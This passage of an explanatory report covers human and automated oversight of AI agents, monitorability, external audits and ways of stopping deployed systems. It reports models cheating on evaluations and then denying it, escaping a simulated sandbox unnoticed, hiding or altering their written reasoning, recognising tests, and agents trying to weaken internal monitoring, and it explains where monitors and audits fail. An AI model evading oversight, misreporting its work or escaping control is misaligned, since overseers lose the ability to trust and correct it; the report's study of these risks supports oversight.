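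People can also trust a machine too little. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with an AI tool that outperformed two thirds of the radiologists who took part. Giving the radiologists its predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because they often overruled its high-confidence predictions.

Another study of radiologists seems to contradict this. In more than 32,000 scans, radiologists overrode an FDA-cleared tool about 2% of the time and were right in nearly nine of every ten disagreements, according to the World Economic Forum's article. That is roughly 640 overrides, of which about 570 were correct. In hundreds of patients, the radiologists caught blood clots that the tool alone would have missed.

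The two figures leave out the errors that radiologists accepted. The share of the tool's errors that they caught is

correct overrides / (correct overrides + errors accepted)

Suppose doctors override 2% of the software's scan readings and are right nine times in ten when they do. They catch 85% of its errors if they accept 100 wrong readings, but only 36% if they accept 1,000. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors are supervising the software has to recheck a sample of the scans where they agreed with it.

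### When is an override a meaningful choice?

Laws often require human oversight without requiring evidence that it works. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made this criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policies. He concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that involving a person makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shifts the blame to that person. Green wanted agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system.

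The later experiments mostly support him, although the 32,000 scans show that some people do catch serious errors. Lawmakers still rely on individual reviewers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that a designated person be able to oversee, question and override a high-risk system. Malaysia has proposed a right to human review by someone with both the authority and the competence to overrule the machine.

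To make a meaningful choice, a reviewer needs authority, competence, time, independent information and an alternative that changes the outcome. A radiologist reading a scan can have all of these. She looks at the same image as the software, she was trained to read it without help, and the patient's treatment depends on what she writes. A Claude Code user answering her sixtieth approval request of the afternoon has full authority to refuse, but she may not understand the command and has strong reason to hurry.

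The analysts had authority and real alternatives, but much of their information came through the agent whose advice they were judging. Making people commit to a view first, as the eight experts who reviewed changes to an agent's improvement rules had to, may only partly solve this problem. Among analysts who stated a preference before the agent argued its case, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed.

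An organisation could improve human review by giving the reviewer a source that the agent doesn't control, such as the raw data or a colleague who hasn't read the agent's argument. Consulting that source takes time, so it makes sense only for a small number of decisions. Software increasingly selects which decisions reach a person.

### Software that approves actions

OpenAI has replaced most permission requests in Codex with review by a second agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how this works with 10,000 actions. Codex carries out 9,280 of them inside a sandbox without asking anyone. The other 720 would reach beyond the sandbox, so the second agent reviews them. It approves 713 and rejects seven. In four of those seven, Codex finds a safer way to continue, and in the other three it stops and asks the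 user.

At one minute each, 720 requests would take a person 12 hours and three would take three minutes. That leaves her time to examine the three properly, but she never sees the other 717. The arrangement is therefore only as good as the reviewing agent. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested how many dangerous actions their systems stop:

| System | Test | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Codex Auto-review | Invented cases in which the agent goes beyond what the user wants | 90.3% |
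| Codex Auto-review | Invented cases in which hostile text misleads the agent | 99.3% |
| Claude Code classifier | Commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 89% |
| Claude Code classifier | 52 real cases in which the agent went too far | 83% |

The tests differ too much to rank the two products. The test in the last row is the most realistic, but its result is the least precise because it has only 52 cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when the classifier missed a dangerous action, it had usually identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask Claude to tidy up a proposed code change without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history. People make this mistake with each other too, and Anthropic has not found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

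The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. But when an agent submits code to human reviewers, it attaches an account of what it did and why. Reviewers tend to accept the stated intent, according to an analysis by researchers from the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI, covered in Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* (2026).

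Evidence from real use also favours the classifier, though less decisively. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety software had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Neither company suggests relying on the software alone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review does not guarantee security or protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Protecting against such a model would also require someone to watch what the agent does inside the sandbox, and preferably to find out why.

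### What monitors read

The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A monitor can read the commands an agent runs, the results it gets back and the model's written chain of thought. Traditional security software adds records of network traffic, and some companies are trying to detect misbehaviour from activity inside the model.

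The written reasoning matters because actions are often ambiguous. An agent may use the same command to copy a customer database whether it is making a backup or preparing to send the data elsewhere. If the agent has written down why it wants the copy, the monitor can tell the difference before the data leaves. Inc. Russia quotes Zack Korman, whose company builds monitoring systems, comparing an agent that writes down its intent to a malicious program that announces it is malicious.

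In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations recommended investing in monitoring a model's written reasoning. They warned that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and might not remain possible. A later paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that monitors that read the reasoning outperform those that see only actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

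A monitor also has to be quick enough. According to the Oxford and SaferAI analysis, published in June, OpenAI monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but the review arrived about 30 minutes later. By then an agent's code might already be part of the company's software. Anthropic also reviewed sessions after they ended, and its staff read about thirty summaries a week. By August, Anthropic was running about 30,000 agents at once, too many for people to follow, so staff depend on software to choose the thirty summaries.

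### Is monitoring getting harder?

AISI reported on 2 December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. It based this on tests of new models before their release. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of these properties weakened faster than AISI had expected when it first warned of the problem in May.

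The first measurement tested how much a model can do without writing down its reasoning. AISI gave models maths problems, did not let them show their working, and rated each problem's difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take the student about six minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40. A monitor that reads written reasoning has nothing to check when a model can do a task without it, and the range of such tasks has grown.

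AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models managed this better than earlier ones, though they still found it hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI has published comparable figures from its own tests. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports how often three of its models followed instructions to alter their reasoning, in passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

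- **GPT-5.5 Thinking:** 1.7%
- **GPT-5.6 Sol:** 16.1%
- **GPT-6 Astra:** 60.9%

In March, Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reported scores between 0.1% and 15.4% for 13 models from several developers. In less than six months, the ability went from rare to common in at least one leading model. The tests measure what a model can do when told to, and AISI's report has no figures on how often models do it in ordinary use.

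A third set of AISI tests checked whether a monitor with access only to a model's actions would detect the model leaving a simulated sandbox. In the least protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the runs in which it tried. The rate was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for the most recent model AISI tested, which it calls DERWENT without naming the developer.

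The 45% comes from AISI's test of a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off. The model refused the task in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. But a developer can't count on refusals to make up for a weak monitor, because the monitor is there for the times when the model doesn't refuse.

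Developers have also reported problems with monitoring their own systems. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, according to 凤凰网科技. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing". OpenAI has also reported that some of its agents tried to weaken the monitoring of its internal work.

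OpenAI offers a more reassuring result in its safety report on Astra. The findings about evasion came largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring, and Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it produced about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour. This probably reflects some real improvement. But the number of warnings depends on how often a model misbehaves and on how often the monitor notices:

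warnings = tasks × rate of misbehaviour × share detected

The number of warnings would also halve if the model misbehaved as often as before but the monitor detected half as much of it. As models become harder to monitor, a drop in warnings becomes weaker evidence that they are behaving well.

### Models that recognise a test

Models also increasingly recognise the staged tests that developers use to check them and their monitors. In 96% of runs in one pre-release AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

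A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic therefore used a stricter measure, which counts only cases where activity inside the model links its awareness of a test to a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 had such cases in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model would look safer than it is if it were more careful during tests, but might look less safe if it treated a test as a game with no consequences.

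Standard tests can also overstate what a monitor catches, partly because researchers often can't be sure whether a model misbehaved. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes this difficulty. A developer could rely less on staged tests by comparing them with records of real use, though misbehaviour is rarer in those records and nobody knows in advance where it is.

### What layers of monitoring can still catch

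AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out, and its own experience supports this. In July, the institute reported that it had given five leading models 475 cybersecurity test runs each and that every model had tried to cheat, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When asked afterwards, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

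AISI caught the cheating by combining manual review with an AI monitor. One model set off a security alert when it tried to reach the institute's own evaluation systems. National Law Review's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They “Cheat”* quotes AISI as saying that, to the best of its knowledge, its reported results contain no undetected cheating. AISI could not have known about cheating that every check missed, but the reviewers clearly found much that neither the models' answers nor their reasoning would have revealed.

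Combining checks works because a dangerous action has to get past all of them. If one check misses a share a of dangerous actions and another misses a share b, and their failures are independent, then

share missed by both = a × b

Two monitors that each miss 30% of bad behaviour would together miss only 9% if their errors were independent, but independence is hard to achieve. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers and the classifier missed the same 110 of the 1,053 commands, close to the roughly 100 expected if their errors were unrelated. Two monitors built on the same model would probably share many more misses, because what fools one is likely to fool the other.

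It therefore helps if the layers use different evidence. A model's actions may reveal bad behaviour when its written reasoning is misleading, and its reasoning may reveal it when the actions look harmless. Simon Willison, a software developer who has followed this year's incidents, told Inc. Russia that he prefers detailed network logs to AI monitors, because a model may produce output that misleads an AI monitor if it detects signs of one. The company Goodfire is developing small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, which should be harder to fake than its outward behaviour. Logs and internal signals are less informative about intentions than readable reasoning, so they can't fully replace it.

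None of these layers stays reliable if the system changes. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers point out that when a company installs a new model, the monitor's rules still reflect the old model's behaviour until someone updates them. In the meantime, staff under pressure tend to add permission exceptions and remove rules that have never caught anything. A system that rewrites its own scaffold every night could create the same mismatch daily. Its operator would have to test the monitor against each new version before that version starts work, and keep the monitor, like the tests in an acceptance gate, out of the system's reach.

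## What can an outside audit establish, and how long does it stay true?

A customer can't see whether a developer tests its monitor against each new version of the AI system, or whether the system could edit that monitor. The developer may promise that both are taken care of, but it benefits if customers believe it. An auditor can examine evidence that the developer won't publish and tell outsiders whether the promise is true. How far they can rely on her findings depends on what she saw, how long she had, and how much has changed since.

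### Testing a model, checking a claim and auditing a company

A test shows what one version of a model did under particular conditions. AISI found that Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, could leave a simulated sandbox unnoticed. That finding doesn't show whether Anthropic's staff follow the company's security rules.

An outside audit can check a claim that a company has made. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had supplied a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. A finding like this doesn't mean that a model is dangerous, since a company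 can reach the right conclusion by a poor argument.

An audit of a whole company covers its models, its computers and how its managers make decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains why narrower checks can mislead. An auditor might correctly find that a company's main product is well controlled, but never see a research model that staff use with much wider permissions. Or the product might have excellent safeguards while its weights are stored on a poorly protected server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without any safeguards.

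METR had one of its staff spend three weeks in March attacking Anthropic's internal agent monitoring. In October it published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, this time with someone from Redwood Research. Both exercises revealed several new vulnerabilities in systems that no customer could have tested.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit.

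| Level | Typical length | What auditors can see | What they could detect | What could escape them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | A few weeks to a few months | One system from the outside, with its safety filters on or off, and a few private documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; anything the company hides |
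| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months at least | Some of the system's internals, samples of training logs, computing records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud; faults outside the sample |
| **AAL-3, high** | Several years | All models and their weights, training data, and safety decisions as managers make them | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that also corrupts the auditors' monitoring tools |
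| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Tricks that nobody has yet thought of |

They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A few assessments had reached AAL-1 when they wrote in January 2026. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year.

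A high AAL means that the auditor is confident in the findings, whether they are good or bad. For example, an AAL-3 audit could establish with little doubt that a company's safeguards are very poor.

The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. Auditors at the first two levels assume that the company may be careless but isn't trying to fool them. Such an audit may be enough for a hospital choosing between suppliers, but not for a slowdown agreed between the United States and China, where each side would suspect the other of cheating. Brundage and colleagues think such an agreement may need AAL-4. AAL-1 also depends partly on reading a model's chain of thought, which is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do.

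### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. That comes to roughly half a year's work for one person.

Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces much of METR's account of its work with Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing figures, staff numbers, spending on agents and internal surveys of how much AI helped each team. It also interviewed about 15 key staff, but particularly sensitive topics were excluded, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. The access resembled AAL-2 in some ways, but METR assessed the speed of research and did not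 audit Anthropic's safety practices as a whole.

Its main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year before)

The estimated speedup was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so in one year Anthropic had made about two years of progress at its earlier pace. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff had answered with little thought, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

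Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If both estimates are right, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

The estimate depends on how it is calculated. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for that last figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index also favours tasks that are easy to mark, so progress on messier work could be slower. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen recently, and further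 automation could speed up research again. METR saw no serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the review.

METR also checked what Anthropic had told the public in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group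 says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Nobody could have found this out without access to the private version, and the finding is the best evidence so far that such audits are useful.

Readers can't check METR's conclusions in the same way. Anthropic's redactions removed much of the roughly 100-page report from the public version. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. It concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

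Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. This is a fair reason not to publish the details, but a much weaker one for keeping them from a regulator. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, executives and in some cases regulators should get the full report, while everyone else gets a summary. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the unredacted version, by subpoena if necessary.

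Outside assessments can be published without heavy redaction. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from their internal agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The speed of research may be harder to discuss than these risks without revealing trade secrets.

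### What happened when New York required audits

Anthropic invited METR in, whereas New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs and promotions. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

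The auditor's main calculation is simple:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest group's selection rate

If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The law requires the employer to publish that ratio, but sets no minimum and doesn't require anyone to stop using a tool that has a low ratio.

In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that 18 had published audit results and 13 had published notices to candidates. They couldn't tell how many of the rest had broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no published audit might not use such software, might have decided that the law didn't apply, or might be ignoring it.

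Enforcement did little to clear this up. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Few complaints are to be expected, because rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved. Penalties start at $500 or less for a first violation, so a company might rationally wait for a complaint before complying.

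A similar law for AI developers would need a public register of who has to be audited, so that people can see when an audit is missing. It would also need inspectors who look for violations themselves.

### Why self-modification shortens an audit's life

An employer can comply fully with the New York law while relying on a test that is almost a year old. That may be adequate for software that rarely changes. But if a system changes every day, a yearly audit covers only one version in 365, and the company is using an unaudited version by the next day.

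Most changes won't matter. Let p be the chance that any one change makes the auditor's finding false. If the changes are independent, then

chance that the finding still holds after n changes = (1 − p)^n

If each change to the product has an independent 1% chance of invalidating an audit finding, a finding has a 74% chance of still being true after a month of daily changes, about 50% after 69 days and under 3% after a year. If the product changed only four times a year, the finding would have a 96% chance of still being true after a year.

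A good acceptance gate lowers p, the chance that any one change invalidates the audit's finding. If p were 0.1%, the finding would have a 69% chance of lasting the year. A customer who wanted to be at least 90% sure that it still held could rely on the audit for 10 changes if p were 1%, or 105 if it were 0.1%. It therefore makes more sense for an audit to expire after a set number of changes than after a set number of months. However, setting that limit requires an estimate of p, and the calculation assumes that changes are independent, which real changes are not, as the accumulating reminders in HarnessX showed.

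An audit finding can go out of date even if the model's weights don't change. Brundage and colleagues describe "configuration drift", in which a company gives the same model a new tool, relaxes a filter or sends some requests elsewhere. They warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one stops being true.

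Audits also take time to publish. METR's review of Anthropic's August report covered the models as of 15 July and came out on 5 November, 113 days later. By then METR had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. A system that rewrote itself every night could have gone through more than a hundred versions in that time.

### How to keep a finding up to date

| Remedy | What prompts a new check | Main weakness |
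|---|---|---|
| **Re-audit after defined changes** | A new model, tool or permission, or a serious incident | Somebody has to recognise the change and report it |
| **Continuous access** | Software notices that the system has moved outside agreed limits | It detects only what its designers chose to measure |
| **Embedded evaluators** | People inside the company see something worrying | A few people can examine only a small part of the work |
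| **Audit of the change process** | The company alters its gate, its tests or the limits on what may change | It can miss a rare bad change |

Brundage and colleagues would combine several audit schedules. Auditors might review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs and releases when they happen, and use software to check fast-changing settings continuously.

Software makes frequent checks affordable, but copies of one model are not independent auditors. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) ran 30 coding agents from one model family on 55 tasks. Most of the agents failed on 23 of the tasks, and on at least one task all 30 failed. The agents were repairing code, not auditing it, but auditors built on one model could well share blind spots too.

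Embedded evaluators spend long periods working inside the company they assess. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

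This is the top of three tiers. Evaluators in the bottom tier examine a narrow topic and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions.

An embedded evaluator can learn about a change before it takes effect, unlike an auditor who visits once a year. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic mentions evaluators watching models during training and following deployment decisions. It also admits that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

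Auditing the change process suits self-modifying systems best, because the process may stay the same from one version to the next. The auditor would check that the agent can't edit its tests, plant some faulty changes to see whether the approval gate rejects them, and recheck a random sample of the changes it accepted. UN rules already take a similar approach to cars, with certification of how manufacturers manage software updates.

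Suppose the gate accepted 365 changes in a year and the auditor retests 60 at random. If 18 of the 365 were harmful, she has about a 96% chance of drawing at least one. That chance falls to about 51% if four were harmful and 16% if only one was. Sampling can show that a gate accepts many harmful changes, but it can't rule out a single edit that gives an agent access to the company's bank account, so she should inspect every change to permissions and sample the rest.

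### Should auditors follow the scaffold?

Developers usually schedule reassessments around training. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, who work at the company OnCorps, think that this overlooks an important kind of change. They consider an agent that keeps revising its work while its weights stay frozen, and score the quality of the work from 0 to 1. If V(0) is the starting quality, B is the highest quality the agent can reach and g(t) is the gain in round t, then

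g(1) + g(2) + g(3) + … ≤ B − V(0)

Since the total is limited, the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. The agent can avoid this only if the set of changes it can make keeps growing.

They then assume that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge that set without changing the weights. For example, an agent might write a script that tests one piece of code in isolation, then attempt repairs it previously had no way to check. They also assume that the weights impose a final ceiling, however good the scaffold becomes. Freezing the weights therefore guarantees a ceiling but gives little information about how the agent reaches it.

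An agent that starts at 0.40 with a ceiling of 0.90 can gain at most 0.50, but the ceiling doesn't determine how quickly. It might gain 0.01 a night for 50 nights, or almost nothing for a month and then 0.45 in one night after building a new tool. An auditor who tested the agent the day before that jump, and planned to return only when the company retrained the model, would badly misjudge what was running a day later.

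The paper's data don't establish that fixed limits on what an agent can reach make its improvements level off. On a benchmark of real software faults, the gains from extra rounds of revision shrank towards zero, but the remaining faults were also fewer and harder, which could explain the decline. In 401 development sessions that used AI, the amount of changed code fell from one commit to the next, but it fell in the same way in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, so the pattern may have nothing to do with such limits. An experiment would settle the matter if it held a model fixed, added abilities to its scaffold one at a time, and measured how many more tasks it could solve. The paper proposes this experiment, but its researchers have not run it.

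An experiment by Hebbar and colleagues also supports the practical advice. Rewriting only the scaffold made an agent far more accurate at classifying criminal cases. The new scaffold may have made better use of abilities the agent already had rather than adding new ones, but either way, an auditor's certification of the first version would have been out of date.

The second assumption is less likely to hold, because a scaffold can send difficult work to a different, stronger model, and then the frozen weights set no ceiling for the whole system. The ceiling also applies to quality, which is a poor guide to danger. An edit can remove a safeguard while performance stays level or improves, as So and colleagues showed, and an audit should catch that even if the agent never becomes more capable.

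The case for auditing scaffolds is stronger than the theory behind it. The paper's title goes too far, though, since its text recommends tracking changes to both the scaffold and the model. Keeta's customer-service model learns through its weights, so an auditor who read only its scaffold would miss most of what it had learned.

### Who audits, who pays and who keeps the secrets?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, and CNA reports that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. A reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. METR's recent criticism of the August report suggests that it has not been very lenient so far, but a company could respond to the next unwelcome finding by choosing a different reviewer. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods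 for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body that can revoke bad auditors' accreditation.

METR accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free use of their models. It is funded by donations, and in August it announced commitments of about $71 million. At $1 million each, that would pay for about 70 AAL-2 audits, but a whole industry can't count on donations. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. At AAL-3 and above, Brundage and colleagues would also require the money to come from someone other than the company under audit. A levy on all frontier developers, paid out to auditors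 by a public body, would meet that condition.

Qualified auditors are harder to find than funding. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents, and points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Anthropic has about 30,000 internal agents, or 5,000 for each of the six METR employees. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists for particular subjects, which would let scarce experts cover more audits but wouldn't increase their number. Krell is right that six people can't cover everything, but they could examine the gate, the monitors and the permissions, where one fault affects thousands of agents.

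Developers worry about leaks, and attackers do target auditors. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. To reduce the risk, a developer can let auditors see secrets only on its own premises and equipment, as companies do when buyers inspect them before a merger. But the developer could then watch what the auditors test and prepare for it next time. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments in which neither side can spy on the other. Anthropic and AISI have tried out such software, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

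### Who has to act on the findings?

Anthropic said in November that it would publish its own analysis of how fast its research was moving, along with new safety measures. At the end of the month it announced the delay to its next training run. METR's findings may have influenced that decision, but Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since September. METR's agreement did not oblige the company to act, and no American regulator could have ordered the delay.

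Customers can give audits some force by requiring them in their contracts. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, especially for hospitals and defence, and that insurers clarify which AI risks they cover. They also want auditors to assume the worst, as financial auditors may, if a company refuses access without a good reason. Otherwise the company could avoid a bad finding by hiding the evidence.

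A contract also has to specify what happens when a finding expires. A benefits office that used a self-modifying agent could agree with the supplier that an audit lapses after a certain number of changes, or immediately if anyone alters the agent's tests or permissions. The agent would then run in its last audited version, with no further changes, until an auditor reviewed it again. The office would lose a few weeks of improvements, but nobody would have to prove that the newer version was dangerous.

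## Can a system be stopped or withdrawn once it is in use?

The benefits office can go back to the last audited version only if the supplier has kept a copy and the copy still works with the office's current records. Otherwise, the office can't use its contractual right to go back. Other ways of stopping an AI system also require someone to prepare before anything goes wrong.

"Switching it off" can mean four different things:

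| Action | What it needs in advance | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop a running agent** | A record of what is running, a stop command the agent can't block, and someone with authority to use it | Its accounts, its files and any work it has handed to other agents |
| **Remove its permissions** | Separate credentials for each agent | The agent itself, and any access it has obtained elsewhere |
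| **Roll back to an earlier version** | A saved copy of the scaffold, memory and weights that still passes today's tests | Everything the newer version has already done |
| **End an organisation's use** | Another way to do the work, and a list of every place that uses the system | The system itself, which other customers may still be using |

Rules tend to focus on stopping a system. According to the Hindustan Times, India's central bank published draft guidance in June 2026 that calls for people to be able to override, suspend or deactivate a model, including through a kill switch. But a bank with no older fraud detector or trained staff to take over will hesitate to switch off its current detector, because it would have to let payments through unchecked or hold them all.

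### Harm grows while people decide

A stop takes time, and the harm usually continues until it takes effect. In the simplest case,

harm before the stop = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

The American broker Knight Capital lost money in all three stages on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician had failed to copy new trading code to one of eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function Knight stopped using in 2003, and on the eighth server that setting still switched on the old function. The function no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept trading. In 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million.

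That is an average of about $10 million a minute. The losses didn't build up evenly, but the average gives a fair idea of what each delay cost.

- **Detecting:** From 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. The market didn't open until 9:30, so someone who understood the emails could have prevented the loss entirely. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
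- **Deciding:** Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened. They had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so engineers looked for the fault while it continued to trade.
- **Acting:** The engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders then activated the old function on those servers too.

The last mistake was to roll back to an earlier version, which increased the rate of harm. That version had been harmless only while no orders arrived with a certain setting switched on. A saved version is therefore a safe fallback only if someone has tested it with the data it will now receive.

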